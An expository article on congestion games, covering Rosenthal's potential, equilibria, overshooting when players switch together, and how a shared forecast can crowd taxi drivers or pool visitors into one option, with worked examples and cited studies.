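# Congestion games and the crowding caused by shared forecasts

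## Congestion games and their equilibria

A congestion game is a mathematical model of choice among shared facilities, such as roads, queues or charging points, in which the cost of using a facility depends only on how many players use it. In most applications the cost rises with that number. For example, traffic slows as more cars join a road. The American economist Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973. Economists, traffic researchers and computer scientists have since studied them, and they also describe how animals spread over feeding grounds.

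A prediction that a road will be clear gives a driver a good reason to take it, but when thousands of drivers read the same prediction, many of them may take the road and congest it. A useful benchmark for judging such a case is an equilibrium, a pattern of traffic in which no driver could do better by changing roads. Rosenthal proved that every congestion game has at least one equilibrium, and that players who keep improving their own position will reach one if they switch one at a time. Drivers who act on the same prediction often switch at the same time, so they may not reach one.

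### Two roads, then any number

Suppose two identical roads lead from a suburb to the city centre, and four drivers must each take one. A road with $n$ drivers on it takes $20 + 20n$ minutes. A driver alone on a road needs 40 minutes, and if all four take the same road, each needs 100.

The drivers are the players of this game and the roads are its resources. A strategy is an option a player can choose, here one road or the other. Each road has the cost function $20 + 20n$.

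Rosenthal's definition is wider. There is a finite set of players and a finite set of resources, and every player has a list of strategies, each of which is a set of resources. On a real road map the resources are stretches of road and a strategy is a whole route. Once everyone has chosen, write $n_r$ for the number of players whose strategy includes resource $r$. Each of those players pays $c_r(n_r)$ for it, where $c_r$ is the cost function of the resource. The total cost to player $i$, who has chosen strategy $s_i$, is

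$$C_i = \sum_{r \in s_i} c_r(n_r).$$

Players may have different strategies open to them, as drivers do when they start from different places, but all players using the same resource must face the same cost and add the same amount to its load. Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, describes congestion games as those in which a player's cost depends on the chosen path and the amount of traffic along it, not on who the other travellers are.

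Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, give a small example with routes of several stretches. Three players, A, B and C, travel from S to T through a network with two points, X and Y, in between. The delay on each stretch depends on the number of users:

| Stretch | 1 user | 2 users | 3 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to X | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| S to Y | 4 | 6 | 7 |
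| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| X to T | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Y to T | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose A takes the route S–X–Y–T, B takes S–X–T and C takes S–Y–T. A and B share the stretch from S to X, where each has a delay of 3. A and C share the stretch from Y to T, where each has a delay of 5. The total delay is 9 for A, 5 for B and 9 for C.

### Nash equilibrium, social cost and very large crowds

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. A driver considering a move from a road with $n$ users to one with $m$ users must compare $c(n)$ with $c(m+1)$, because the move adds a car to the new road.

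When two of the four drivers take each road, everyone needs 60 minutes and a driver who switched roads would need 80, so this split is an equilibrium. A 3:1 split is not, because each of the three drivers on the busier road needs 80 minutes and could cut that to 60 by switching. A 4:0 split is even further from equilibrium. The three travellers in the network are not in equilibrium either, since C could take S–X–T at a cost of 8 instead of 9.

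Four drivers can divide evenly between two roads in six ways, and all six are equilibria, so the game doesn't determine which driver takes which road. These equilibria are *pure*: each player makes one definite choice. In a *mixed* equilibrium, players choose at random, with probabilities such that no player can do better by choosing differently. The drivers are in a mixed equilibrium if each picks a road by tossing a fair coin. The average journey then takes 70 minutes instead of 60, because three or four drivers end up on the same road in five cases out of eight.

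Social cost is the total cost to all players, or equivalently the average. It is 240 minutes when the four drivers split evenly and 400 when they all share a road. In this game the pure equilibria also have the lowest social cost, but in other congestion games the players can settle into an equilibrium whose social cost is far above the minimum.

Players can reach an equilibrium without reasoning about it. *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) cites a 1979 experiment in which the biologist Manfred Milinski fed six sticklebacks from the two ends of a tank. On average, the fish divided themselves in proportion to the food arriving at each end, so none could have eaten faster by switching ends.

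For very large crowds, it is easier to work with shares of the traffic than with individual cars, because one driver more or less makes no measurable difference to the delay. The equilibrium is then called a Wardrop equilibrium, after John Wardrop, who formulated it for road traffic in 1952. In this equilibrium, all routes in use take equal time and no unused route is faster.

Suppose a share $x$ of a large crowd uses road 1, which takes $20 + 80x$ minutes, and the rest use a longer road 2, which takes $40 + 80(1-x)$ minutes. The two times are equal when $x = 5/8$, and both roads then take 70 minutes. If there is also a road 3 that takes 75 minutes even when empty, nobody uses it, and this split is still an equilibrium. At an even split, road 1 would take 60 minutes and road 2 would take 80, so drivers would switch from road 2 to road 1 until the times were equal.

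Roughgarden proves that a Wardrop equilibrium always exists when the cost functions are continuous and never fall as traffic grows, and that all equilibria of the same game give the same cost on every resource. We can therefore speak of a single equilibrium travel time for a very large crowd. A game with a finite number of players may not have one, because it can have several equilibria with different costs.

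### Rosenthal's potential

It is not obvious that a game must have a pure equilibrium. In matching pennies two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser wants to change. Rosenthal ruled this out for congestion games by attaching a single number to every combination of choices, now called the potential:

$$\Phi = \sum_r \bigl[\, c_r(1) + c_r(2) + \dots + c_r(n_r) \,\bigr].$$

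$\Phi$ can be pictured as the total amount collected if players arrive one at a time and each pays the price at the time they arrive. They owe nothing more when others arrive later.

When one player switches strategies and everybody else stays put, $\Phi$ changes by the same amount as that player's cost. We can prove this by sorting the resources into those the player keeps, those the player leaves and those the player joins.

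A resource that the player keeps has as many users after the switch as before. It adds nothing to the change in $\Phi$ or to the change in the player's cost. A resource that the player leaves loses one user, so its bracket in the formula loses the last term, $c_r(n_r)$, and this is what the player was paying there. A resource that the player joins gains one user, so its bracket gains the term $c_r(n_r + 1)$, and this is what the player now pays there. Therefore

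$$\Delta\Phi = \sum_{r\ \text{joined}} c_r(n_r+1) \;-\; \sum_{r\ \text{left}} c_r(n_r) = \Delta C_i .$$

Fabrikant and colleagues derive the same identity with a shorter argument. The sum of the costs that players face on arrival does not depend on the order in which they arrive, so the player who moves can always be counted as the last arrival, who faces the full current cost. Neither version requires costs to rise with the number of users, but both require that all users of a resource face the same cost and that each counts as one user.

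A pure Nash equilibrium therefore exists. Finitely many players with finitely many strategies have finitely many combinations of choices, so at least one combination minimizes $\Phi$. No player can lower $\Phi$ by switching alone from that combination. This means no player can lower their own cost by switching alone, so the combination is a Nash equilibrium.

Players converge to an equilibrium if they switch one at a time, in any order, each only when they would gain by it. Each switch lowers $\Phi$, so the players never return to a combination they have left. Since there are finitely many combinations, the switching must end, and it can end only where nobody would gain by another switch. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, who developed the general theory of games with a potential in 1996, called this the finite improvement property.

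The three travellers from S to T illustrate the identity. At the start $\Phi$ is 18. C saves 1 by moving to S–X–T, and $\Phi$ drops to 17. A's cost is now 7, and moving to S–Y–T reduces it to 5, which brings $\Phi$ down to 15. After that nobody gains by moving. Social cost starts at 23 and is still 23 after the first switch, because C's move lowers C's cost by 1 and A's by 2 but raises B's by 3. It falls to 17 after the second switch. Fabrikant and colleagues note that $\Phi$ has no natural interpretation as social welfare, so we should not expect every switch that lowers it to help the group.

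Fabrikant and colleagues proved that in some networks, every sequence of improving switches from certain starting points is exponentially long. They also proved that finding a pure equilibrium of a general network game is as hard as any search problem in which a potential of this sort guarantees a solution. A fast algorithm does exist when all travellers share the same start and destination. In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) give strong evidence that no fast method exists in general for finding mixed equilibria, in which players randomise, even when the delay on each stretch is proportional to the number of users.

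Traffic in a large city may therefore not be at an exact equilibrium. But when each player picks a single resource, as a taxi driver picks a district or the owner of an electric car picks a charging point, players who take turns switching to their best option reach an equilibrium quickly.

### Switching one at a time and all at once

For the four drivers, the potential has three possible values. A road with one user contributes 40, a road with two contributes 40 + 60, and so on up to 40 + 60 + 80 + 100 for a road with four.

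| Split | Minutes per driver | Social cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:0 | 100 | 400 | 280 |
| 3:1 | 80 and 40 | 280 | 220 |
| 2:2 | 60 | 240 | 200 |

All four drivers start on the same road. One moves to the empty road and shortens their trip from 100 minutes to 40, and the potential also falls by 60, to 220. A second driver follows and shortens their trip from 80 minutes to 60, and the potential falls by 20, to 200. A third driver would lengthen their trip from 60 minutes to 80 by switching, so the drivers are in equilibrium after two switches.

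If all four drivers decide at the same moment, each sees that the other road is empty and correctly works out that it would take 40 minutes with one car on it. All four switch, so each now needs 100 minutes on that road, and the potential is still 280. If they respond in the same way next time, they all switch back.

A simultaneous move has the same result as a series of single moves, so the total change in the potential $\Phi$ is the sum of the changes from each. The first driver's move lowers $\Phi$ by 60, the second's lowers it by 20, the third's raises it by 20 and the fourth's raises it by 60, for a total of zero. If the drivers had moved one at a time, the third and fourth would have seen the new traffic and stayed where they were. When all four move together, each relies on a calculation that is correct only for the first.

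When several drivers switch roads at once, they can make congestion worse instead of just moving it to the other road. At a 3:1 split, each of the three drivers on the busy road expects to cut their time from 80 minutes to 60 by switching. If all three switch, all four drivers take 100 minutes, including the one who previously took 40. The social cost rises from 280 minutes to 400.

Moving together is harmless if few enough players do it. If only two of the four drivers had left the crowded road, the group would have reached the 2:2 equilibrium in a single step. In *Concurrent Imitation Dynamics in Congestion Games*, Ackermann, Fischer and colleagues (2008) call it overshooting when too many players move to the same option and may end up with longer delays than before. In their model, every player in each round looks at one other player picked at random and may copy that player's route if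 it would be faster. They prove that Rosenthal's potential then falls on average from round to round, as long as the probability of copying is low enough.

How low the chance of moving must be depends on how steeply delays rise. Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with two roads, one with a constant delay and one with a delay of $x^d$ for $x$ users, where most players start on the constant road. If the chance of moving depends only on the size of the gain, the players who move raise the delay on the second road by roughly $d$ times the gap that attracted them. Dividing the chance of moving by $d$ corrects for this. The four drivers can get some of the same benefit by flipping coins. If they start in a 4:0 split and each switches roads only on heads, the expected potential after one round is 220 instead of 280.

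In some games with a potential, play can usually reach an equilibrium even when everyone moves simultaneously. In *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) drew the potential at random for every combination of choices and had all players respond simultaneously to the previous round. With two players and many strategies, play almost always fell into a two-step cycle. Two drivers with two identical roads do the same when both take the first road and then both take the second, although the pure equilibria have one driver on each road. With three or more players, however, the simulations usually reached an equilibrium, and did so quickly.

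That finding is less reassuring for road traffic, because drivers stuck on the same road compare the same two travel times and reach the same conclusion. In a randomly drawn game, the players have unrelated reasons to move, so they rarely all move to the same place.

Shared information tends to create this situation. Drivers who learn about delays from their own trips find out different things on different days and switch routes at different times, but drivers who consult one source get the same figures, and the effect can appear even if they don't set off together. *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information* (2005) models a large number of agents who see delays on a bulletin board that changes only at intervals, and who reconsider their routes at random moments. Everyone who does so between two updates reacts to the same old numbers. For the purposes of Rosenthal's argument, those agents move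 simultaneously, because none of them can see what the others have done since the last update.

### Where the potential argument breaks down

Rosenthal's proof adds the players one at a time and requires the sum of their costs on arrival to be the same in any order. Suppose a lorry takes up as much room as two cars. If a car arrives first, its cost is that of a load of 1, and the lorry's is that of a load of 3. If the lorry arrives first, its cost is that of a load of 2, and the car's is that of a load of 3. The sums differ, and the simple formula for $\Phi$ no longer works. The same thing happens if two drivers assign different costs to the same delay.

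When players differ in size, a pure equilibrium may not exist. Roughgarden constructs a network with four routes and two players, a small one who sends one unit of traffic and a large one who sends two. When the small player takes route 4, the large player's best reply is route 3. The small player then prefers route 1, the large player answers with route 2, and the small player goes back to route 4. No pair of routes is a best reply for both players. Even deciding whether a given game with unequal players has a pure equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, according to *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games*.

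Differences in taste cause fewer problems. Milchtaich proved that a pure equilibrium always exists when each player picks a single resource and has a personal cost function for each one, although players who switch one at a time may never reach it. In his example, three players choose among three options. Each player has a favourite, which is excellent when used alone and very poor when shared, a fallback, which is decent when used alone and suffers less from sharing, and a third option that is useless to them. The three players have different favourites, and each player's fallback is another player's favourite. A player who moves to a fallback therefore spoils it for the player who likes it best, and that player then leaves for their own fallback. In between, players return to favourites that have become empty. After six moves, each of which benefits the player who makes it, all three are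 back where they started.

But the cycle lasts only if the players move in one particular order. Milchtaich showed that if they move in random order, they reach an equilibrium with probability one. This can take a very long time, though. *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics* (2008) contains games of this type in which the expected number of random switches grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the game. No cycle can arise with only two options, so the result for two roads holds even if some drivers mind delay more than others. Milchtaich found that it also holds when players differ in size. With three options, however, a game between three players who differ in both size and taste may have no pure equilibrium.

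Monderer and Shapley showed that, apart from trivial variations, congestion games as Rosenthal defined them are the only games that have an exact potential. Theorists need different tools for other games. *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (2026) proves that a pure equilibrium exists in a broad class of large-crowd games without a potential. The proof uses a version of the game in which small random disturbances affect each player's choice.

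A separate difficulty is that hard limits on capacity can leave a game without an equilibrium. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026) includes a large-crowd example, though games of the same type always have an equilibrium if the limits never bind. The cause is the jump in cost at the limit. Adding a car to a busy road makes every journey a little longer, but at a charging station with ten sockets and no room to wait, the eleventh car gets no charge.

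## How a shared forecast can cause a crowd

A taxi company has 100 taxis and serves two districts. One morning, 60 people will want a taxi in district A and 40 in district B. Drivers choose a district in advance, and each has time for one fare. The company predicts the demand correctly and sends every driver the same forecast.

The drivers are playing a congestion game in which a driver's cost is the chance of finding no rider. If 60 or fewer taxis go to A, they all find riders. If a larger number $n$ go, each has a $60/n$ chance of finding one. The same rule holds in B, with 40 in place of 60. In the only pure equilibrium, 60 taxis go to A and 40 to B, and all 100 find a rider.

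Suppose that without a forecast, the drivers would divide evenly between A and B. All 50 in A would find riders, as would 40 of the 50 in B, for a total of 90 pickups. If all the drivers read the forecast and go to A, they make only 60 pickups, even though the forecast was accurate. The other 40 drivers have no fare, while 40 people in B have no taxi.

Now let a share $s$ of the drivers follow the forecast to A while the rest still divide evenly. Then $50 + 50s$ taxis go to A and $50 - 50s$ go to B, and the number of pickups is

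$$P(s) = \begin{cases} 90 + 50s & \text{if } s \le 0.2, \\ 110 - 50s & \text{if } s \ge 0.2. \end{cases}$$

Until A has as many taxis as riders, each extra taxi there finds a rider, and B has taxis to spare. Each taxi beyond that number finds no rider in A and leaves a rider in B without a taxi.

| Share following the forecast | Taxis in A | Taxis in B | Pickups | Chance of a fare in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
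| 0 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 70 | 30 | 90 | 86% |
| 0.7 | 85 | 15 | 75 | 71% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60% |

A becomes crowded once $s$ exceeds 0.2, because a driver there could then do better by switching to B. But the forecast still does more good than harm until $s$ reaches 0.4.

These thresholds depend on how uneven the demand is. With 55 riders in A and 45 in B, pickups peak at $s = 0.1$ and fall below the no-forecast level once $s$ exceeds 0.2. With 80 riders in A and 20 in B, the forecast helps even if every driver follows it, because they make 80 pickups instead of the 70 they would make if they split evenly. So if drivers respond to a small difference as strongly as to a large one, publicising the small difference is more likely to reduce pickups.

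They also depend on what the drivers would have done without the forecast. If the drivers had already learned from long experience to divide 60:40, the forecast could only reduce pickups. If a share $s$ followed it to A and the rest divided 60:40, there would be $100 - 40s$ pickups.

### The argument in five premises

The taxi example is one case of a general argument:

1. An option's value falls as more people choose it.
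2. The forecast points most of its recipients to the same option.
3. They act before they see what the others do.
4. The forecast does not allow for their response.
5. Those who respond exceed the room available.

The conclusion is that the outcome is worse than it would have been with no forecast.

Strictly, the last premise must be stronger for the argument to hold. District A has room for ten more taxis than would go there without a forecast. An eleventh would create a crowd, but pickups fall below 90 only when more than 20 taxis switch, which is more than twice as many as there is room for. That multiple depends on how costs rise.

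Traffic engineers met this problem when they began to plan electronic route guidance. Kaysi's 1992 MIT doctoral thesis, *Framework and Models for the Provision of Real-Time Driver Information*, uses the term "overreaction" for cases where drivers' response to traffic information moves congestion from one road to another, sometimes back and forth. The thesis mentions a French radio service whose advice to holidaymakers on routes and departure days had this effect in some years, but it gives no figures for how large the effect was. It also cites a 1979 simulation in which traffic could oscillate between routes when 90% of drivers received directions to the shortest one.

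### What happens when a premise fails

Some options don't get worse when more people choose them. If 150 people wanted a taxi in district A, all 100 drivers could follow the forecast there and find a fare. Similarly, everyone in a city can carry an umbrella because of a weather forecast without making anyone's umbrella less useful.

The company could also avoid the crowd by sending drivers different messages. If it directs 60 of them to A and 40 to B, and they all comply, it gets 100 pickups. If only half comply and the rest divide evenly, 55 taxis go to A and 45 to B, for 95 pickups. It can correct for this by directing 70 drivers to A and 30 to B, which restores the 60:40 split. *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (2010) recommends both varying the messages and correcting for noncompliance in road traffic. It reports that drivers in laboratory experiments came close to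 the best possible division when each got a personal recommendation.

Without traffic information, drivers may spread out because they have different ideas about where to go. Kaysi points out that information reduces this variety: as drivers' estimates of travel times converge on the true values, those with similar preferences converge on the same routes at the same hours. Kaysi calls this concentration and distinguishes it from overreaction because it can happen even if every driver is perfectly rational. A better forecast is therefore not a complete solution to crowding. De Palma, Arnott and Lindsey (1991) also questioned whether guidance and information necessarily reduce congestion.

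Crowding is also much less likely if people choose one at a time and can see earlier choices, as in the example of the four drivers and two roads. Once 60 taxis have left for A, the next driver goes to B. Early drivers have to rely on later ones to behave sensibly, which is reasonable to expect. Milchtaich (1998), in *Crowding Games are Sequentially Solvable*, proved that when players who share the same set of options move in turn and see all earlier moves, far-sighted play can always end in an equilibrium of the original, simultaneous game. The drivers need to know about departures, though. If the journey to A takes 20 minutes, a count of the taxis waiting there misses everyone who set off in the last 20 minutes.

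Kaysi says overreaction happens when drivers, the information system or both fail to predict how everyone will use the information, so either side could correct it. A driver who expects all the others to rush to A should go to B, and the company could look for a fixed-point forecast, one that comes true once people have responded to it. Updating the forecast after each round may not be enough on its own. If the new forecast shows that A was overcrowded yesterday, all the taxis may go to B today, like the four drivers who kept switching roads together, and there will be only 40 pickups.

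Finally, so few people may respond that the option can absorb them. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* uses a traffic model much like the taxi example. Some drivers receive travel times, and the rest pick a route at random. The 2021 study found that when the travel times were out of date, the random drivers offset the informed drivers' overreaction. When the travel times were very out of date, the roads could carry more traffic if everyone chose at random than if everyone followed them. But with too few informed drivers, congestion set in at lower traffic volumes than when all drivers were informed. As with the taxis, an intermediate share of informed drivers can be better than either extreme.

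Guidance helped in other simulations. In one that Kaysi describes, 20% of drivers diverted after a warning about a blocked road, and the queue cleared 32 minutes earlier. In another, of a guidance system for London, total travel time fell by 2.5% when 10% of vehicles received guidance and by 6.2% when all of them did. So crowding is not inevitable, even when everyone has guidance. The London simulation assigned guided vehicles to routes according to each day's conditions, which probably spread them out in a way that a single message to all drivers would not.

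People may also stop following advice that has worked badly for them. Kaysi cites a survey of commuters who had tried a guidance system called ALI-SCOUT. They had come to believe that they could do better themselves, so very few followed its directions. In the taxi example, a loss of trust would help at first by reducing $s$ from 1 towards 0.2, but if nobody trusted the forecast, its benefit would disappear. In the laboratory experiment in *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, giving everyone information was counterproductive in the short run but made outcomes more efficient in the long run.

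### True forecasts and self-defeating ones

The taxi company predicted demand, and the drivers could not make that prediction false, because 60 people wanted a taxi in A whether 50 taxis came or 100. The company could instead have predicted the drivers' choices by announcing that 50 would go to each district. Or it could have predicted congestion by announcing that a driver in A was certain to get a fare while a driver in B had an 80% chance.

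Both predictions are correct if nobody sees them. If all the drivers see them and go to A, the prediction of 50 taxis in each district is wrong, and so is the prediction of congestion. The chance of a fare in A is now 60%, while a single driver who went to B instead would be certain to get one. A forecast of congestion depends on drivers' choices as well as demand, so it can be wrong even when the demand figures are perfect.

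*Designing Shared Information Displays for Agents of Varying Strategic Sophistication* (Zhang, Hartline and Hullman, 2024) describes a display built for an experiment modelled on Chicago taxis. The display showed how many drivers would go to each district and their chances of a pickup, assuming that drivers followed their past habits and had not seen the display. Zhang and colleagues note that a driver who responds to such figures may be surprised when they are wrong. The driver may well blame the data or the model, although both could have been accurate until the company showed the forecast to everyone.

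A self-defeating forecast becomes false because of how people respond to it. The American sociologist Robert Merton discussed the idea in a 1936 article, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. His better-known essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), covers the opposite case. In its example, a sound bank fails because depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. In a footnote to the essay, Merton calls a prediction a "suicidal prophecy" if it changes people's behaviour so much that it does not come true. Predictions about nature have neither effect, and Merton observes that forecasts of the return of Halley's comet do not alter its orbit.

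Each withdrawal from the bank gives the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw, but each taxi that arrives in a crowded district gives other drivers more reason to stay away.

Checking whether a forecast came true is a poor way to find out whether it helped. When 20% of the drivers act on the prediction that a driver in B has only an 80% chance of a fare, B is left with exactly 40 taxis, and every driver there finds a rider. The prediction is now false, but pickups have risen from 90 to 100. The forecast of demand, however, stays true even when it reduces pickups to 60.

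A crowd in district A after a forecast doesn't prove that the forecast caused it, because drivers might have gone there anyway. A better test is to ask whether the crowd would have formed without the forecast. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes this kind of test for Merton's bank and similar cases, asking whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. Biggs adds that researchers have paid little attention to self-defeating predictions, although they may be of considerable importance.

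### Crowding and information cascades

People can also end up in the same place by copying one another. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models of how this happens among rational people. In an information cascade, people ignore their own information because they think they can learn more from the choices others have already made.

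Suppose the taxi company sends no forecast. One district is holding a festival with more than enough riders for all 100 taxis, and the other is empty. Each driver has a private tip about where the festival is, and each tip is right two times out of three. The drivers leave one at a time and can see where the earlier ones went.

The first driver has a tip for A and goes there. The second also has a tip for A and goes there too. The third has a tip for B, but can work out that the first two probably had tips for A. Two tips outweigh one, so the third driver also goes to A. The third would have gone to A with either tip, so the fourth learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the third. Everyone else goes to A for the same reason. If drivers whose evidence is evenly balanced follow their own tip, the whole fleet ends up in the empty district one time in five.

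In this story, having many taxis in one district does no harm. If the festival is in A, it is best for all 100 to go there. If they go to the wrong district, it is because about 98 of the tips went unused, and pooling the tips would almost certainly solve the problem. When a shared forecast causes a crowd, by contrast, A really does have more riders and every driver already knows it, so pooling what they know about demand would not help. The drivers lack information about one another's choices, so seeing earlier choices would have prevented the crowd, even though it started the cascade.

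A long queue outside a restaurant is a sign of both good food and a long wait. Veeraraghavan and Debo's *Herding in Queues with Waiting Costs* (2010) studies customers who choose between two congested services of unknown value. It finds that customers may follow one another less if they try to minimise later regret.

*Congested Observational Learning* (Eyster, Galeotti and colleagues, 2014) adds congestion costs to the standard cascade model. In one version, each person gains 1 from choosing the better option and loses $k$ for every earlier person who chose the same one. With $k = 0.1$, a diner would accept a restaurant known to be worse if that meant ten fewer people in the queue. A herd, in which everyone makes the same choice from some point on, is impossible in this version because the queue eventually becomes so long that someone goes elsewhere.

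The queue also helps people learn. When it is just long enough to make the choice close, the next diner follows their private tip, and everyone behind can infer the tip from the choice. If private tips are right two times out of three and there are no congestion costs, people can never become more than 80% confident about which restaurant is better from watching earlier choices alone. With $k = 0.1$, that confidence ends up above 96%, and with $k = 0.01$, above 99.6%. Learning is slower in the second case because the queue has to grow longer before a diner will choose the other restaurant.

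Even so, the public never becomes certain in this version. Each new diner changes the difference between the two queues by one person. When $k = 0.1$ and confidence is above roughly 96%, a private tip affects a diner's decision only if the queue difference falls within a range less than one person wide. The difference can jump over this range, so people alternate between the restaurants purely to avoid the queue. Their choices then no longer reveal anything, which makes this an information cascade without a herd.

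The outcome is different if people care about the share, rather than the number, of earlier diners who chose a restaurant. Eyster and colleagues show that herds can still form when this share matters little enough ($k$ below 1), but that the public eventually learns the truth when $k$ is 1 or more. All these results concern an endless line of people, so they give little guidance about a fleet of 100 taxis on one morning.

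Congestion costs can even increase copying among the first few people in the line. *Herding driven by the desire to differ* (Heinsalu, 2019) considers people who receive either strong or weak tips. Without congestion costs, the second person may copy the first unless a strong tip points the other way. The third person therefore learns little when the first two agree, and may still act on a strong tip against them. With a congestion cost, even a weak tip the other way is enough to make the second person choose differently. If the second person still copies the first, the third can infer that both had tips favouring that choice, and copies them despite any tip to the contrary.

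In Heinsalu's numerical example, the probability that the third person copies the first two regardless of private information rises from 0 to about 0.98. This copying is mostly harmless because strong tips are so common and reliable that the first two people are both wrong only about once in 7,000 cases.

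## Forecasts that allow for the response to them

A taxi company that knows how its drivers respond to forecasts can predict their response to a forecast before publishing it, and adjust the figures. But the drivers will respond to the adjusted forecast too, so the company must adjust it again. It isn't obvious that this process ever leads to a forecast that comes true.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a forecast published with enough authority would change the economic activity it described, and that this made economic forecasting impossible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the first formal reply to two works from 1954.

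### A public forecast that comes true

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster keeps secret, from public ones, which can change the events they predict. They asked when a public prediction of a market price would still be correct. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election forecasts, which may draw voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog.

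Suppose a swimming pool has a morning and an evening session, and each day its staff announce the share $a$ of visitors they expect in the morning. The share who actually come in the morning is $y = R(a)$, where $R$ is the response function. A fixed-point forecast is a value of $a$ for which $R(a) = a$.

At least one such forecast exists if $R$ is continuous, which means that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. The difference $R(a) - a$ can't be negative at $a = 0$ or positive at $a = 1$, because every share lies between 0 and 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must be zero for some $a$, and that forecast comes true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the proof to forecasts of several numbers. Real crowds consist of whole people, so $R$ moves in small steps and the best forecast may be off by a fraction of a person.

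Let the pool's response function be

$$y = 1.3 - 1.6a,$$

except that $y$ stays at 0 or 1 where the formula would go beyond them. A forecast of 60% puts off so many people that only 34% come in the morning, while a forecast of 40% attracts 66%. A forecast of 50% comes true. It is the only one that does, because the more morning visitors the pool predicts, the fewer come. In a bank run, where the outcome rises with the forecast, there can be several fixed points.

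The proof alone isn't enough for a forecaster to find the right figure. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose half of the pool's visitors never read the forecast, and 30% of these non-readers come in the morning whatever it says. The overall response becomes $y = 0.8 - 0.8a$, and the fixed point moves from 50% to about 44%. If the pool wrongly assumed everyone read its forecast, it would announce 50%, but only 40% of visitors would come in the morning.

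Economists have disagreed about how often a correct public forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that in most cases of self-defeating predictions, at least one correct prediction exists in principle.

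Palacio-Vera's own model gives a more hopeful result for crowding. It contains "hermits", such as drivers avoiding traffic jams, who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", such as depositors in a bank run, who do the same as others. Everyone revises their expectations after a mistake. If the group has a significant proportion of hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. In such a group, people's own experience brings them to a stable equilibrium, and a forecast of that equilibrium gives them no reason to leave it. This result helps a forecaster whose audience has had time to learn, but it is less helpful when a service is new.

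### Self-fulfilling forecasts and equilibrium

A forecast that comes true could still describe a bad outcome. Geiger, Besserve and colleagues (2018), in *Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory*, studied what an accurate forecast guarantees its users. In their model, each user has some private information, such as the time of their next meeting, and chooses one of several slots. A central assistant publishes probabilities for how crowded the slots will be, and each user picks the best slot assuming these probabilities are right.

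Geiger and colleagues proved that if the forecast is self-fulfilling, meaning that outcomes occur with the announced probabilities, then the users' choices form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. This is a Nash equilibrium for players with private information, in which each player's choice is the best one on average, given what that player knows. The core of the proof is that every user has made the best choice given the forecast, and the forecast correctly describes what the others do, so every user has made the best choice given what the others do.

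The theorem also has a converse. If the assistant announces the outcome of a strict equilibrium, in which every player would lose by switching, users will respond by producing it. When a game has several equilibria, the forecast can therefore determine which one people play, without their needing to reason about one another.

The result depends on three assumptions. First, all users trust the forecast and act on it. If some ignore it, an accurate forecast may not produce an equilibrium. At the pool where half of the visitors don't read the forecast, 44% of visitors come to the morning session, as predicted. At that level of crowding, about 59% of people would prefer the morning, but only 30% of the non-readers go then, so many of them would gain by switching.

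Second, users can judge each slot from the forecast and their own private information, and no single user's choice noticeably changes the outcome they care about. Third, users know no more about one another than the public information reveals. A swimmer who has heard that a school class is coming in the morning could do better than the forecast. Geiger and colleagues defend the assumption that users trust the forecast by noting that nobody gains by ignoring it once it is self-fulfilling.

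An accurate forecast therefore prevents crowding in this theory's sense, because no user would gain by switching alone. The equilibrium may still have a higher social cost than necessary.

### When everyone responds alike

The existence proof fails for the 100 taxi drivers if they are all identical. District A has 60 riders and district B has 40, and the company now announces how many taxis will go to A. If it announces fewer than 60, A looks better and every driver goes there. If it announces more than 60, they all go to B. At exactly 60 the districts are equally good, but drivers who break ties in the same way still all choose the same one. The number of taxis that go to A therefore jumps from 100 to 0 around an announcement of 60, and no announcement comes true.

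Announcing probabilities wouldn't help. Identical drivers would still all make the same choice, so the number in A would be either 0 or 100. If the company announced that one of these was certain, the drivers would produce the other. If it gave each some chance, it would still be wrong, because the drivers' response to that forecast would make one of them certain.

Differences between people smooth out the jump. Geiger and colleagues proved that a self-fulfilling forecast exists for a very large crowd with sufficiently diverse preferences, even if the assistant sees only total numbers and never learns who went where. A simple case of their model shows how much diversity matters. Let $w$ be the width of the range of tastes, from the person who most prefers the evening to the one who most prefers the morning, with people spread evenly over it. Let $k$ be the amount by which the morning loses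 appeal, relative to the evening, as its expected share rises from 0 to 1. Then

$$R(a) = \text{constant} - \frac{k}{w}\,a.$$

At the pool, $k/w$ is 1.6, so crowding matters somewhat more than the widest difference in taste. If people's tastes became more alike, $w$ would shrink and the line would become steeper, until it dropped vertically, as it does for the identical taxi drivers.

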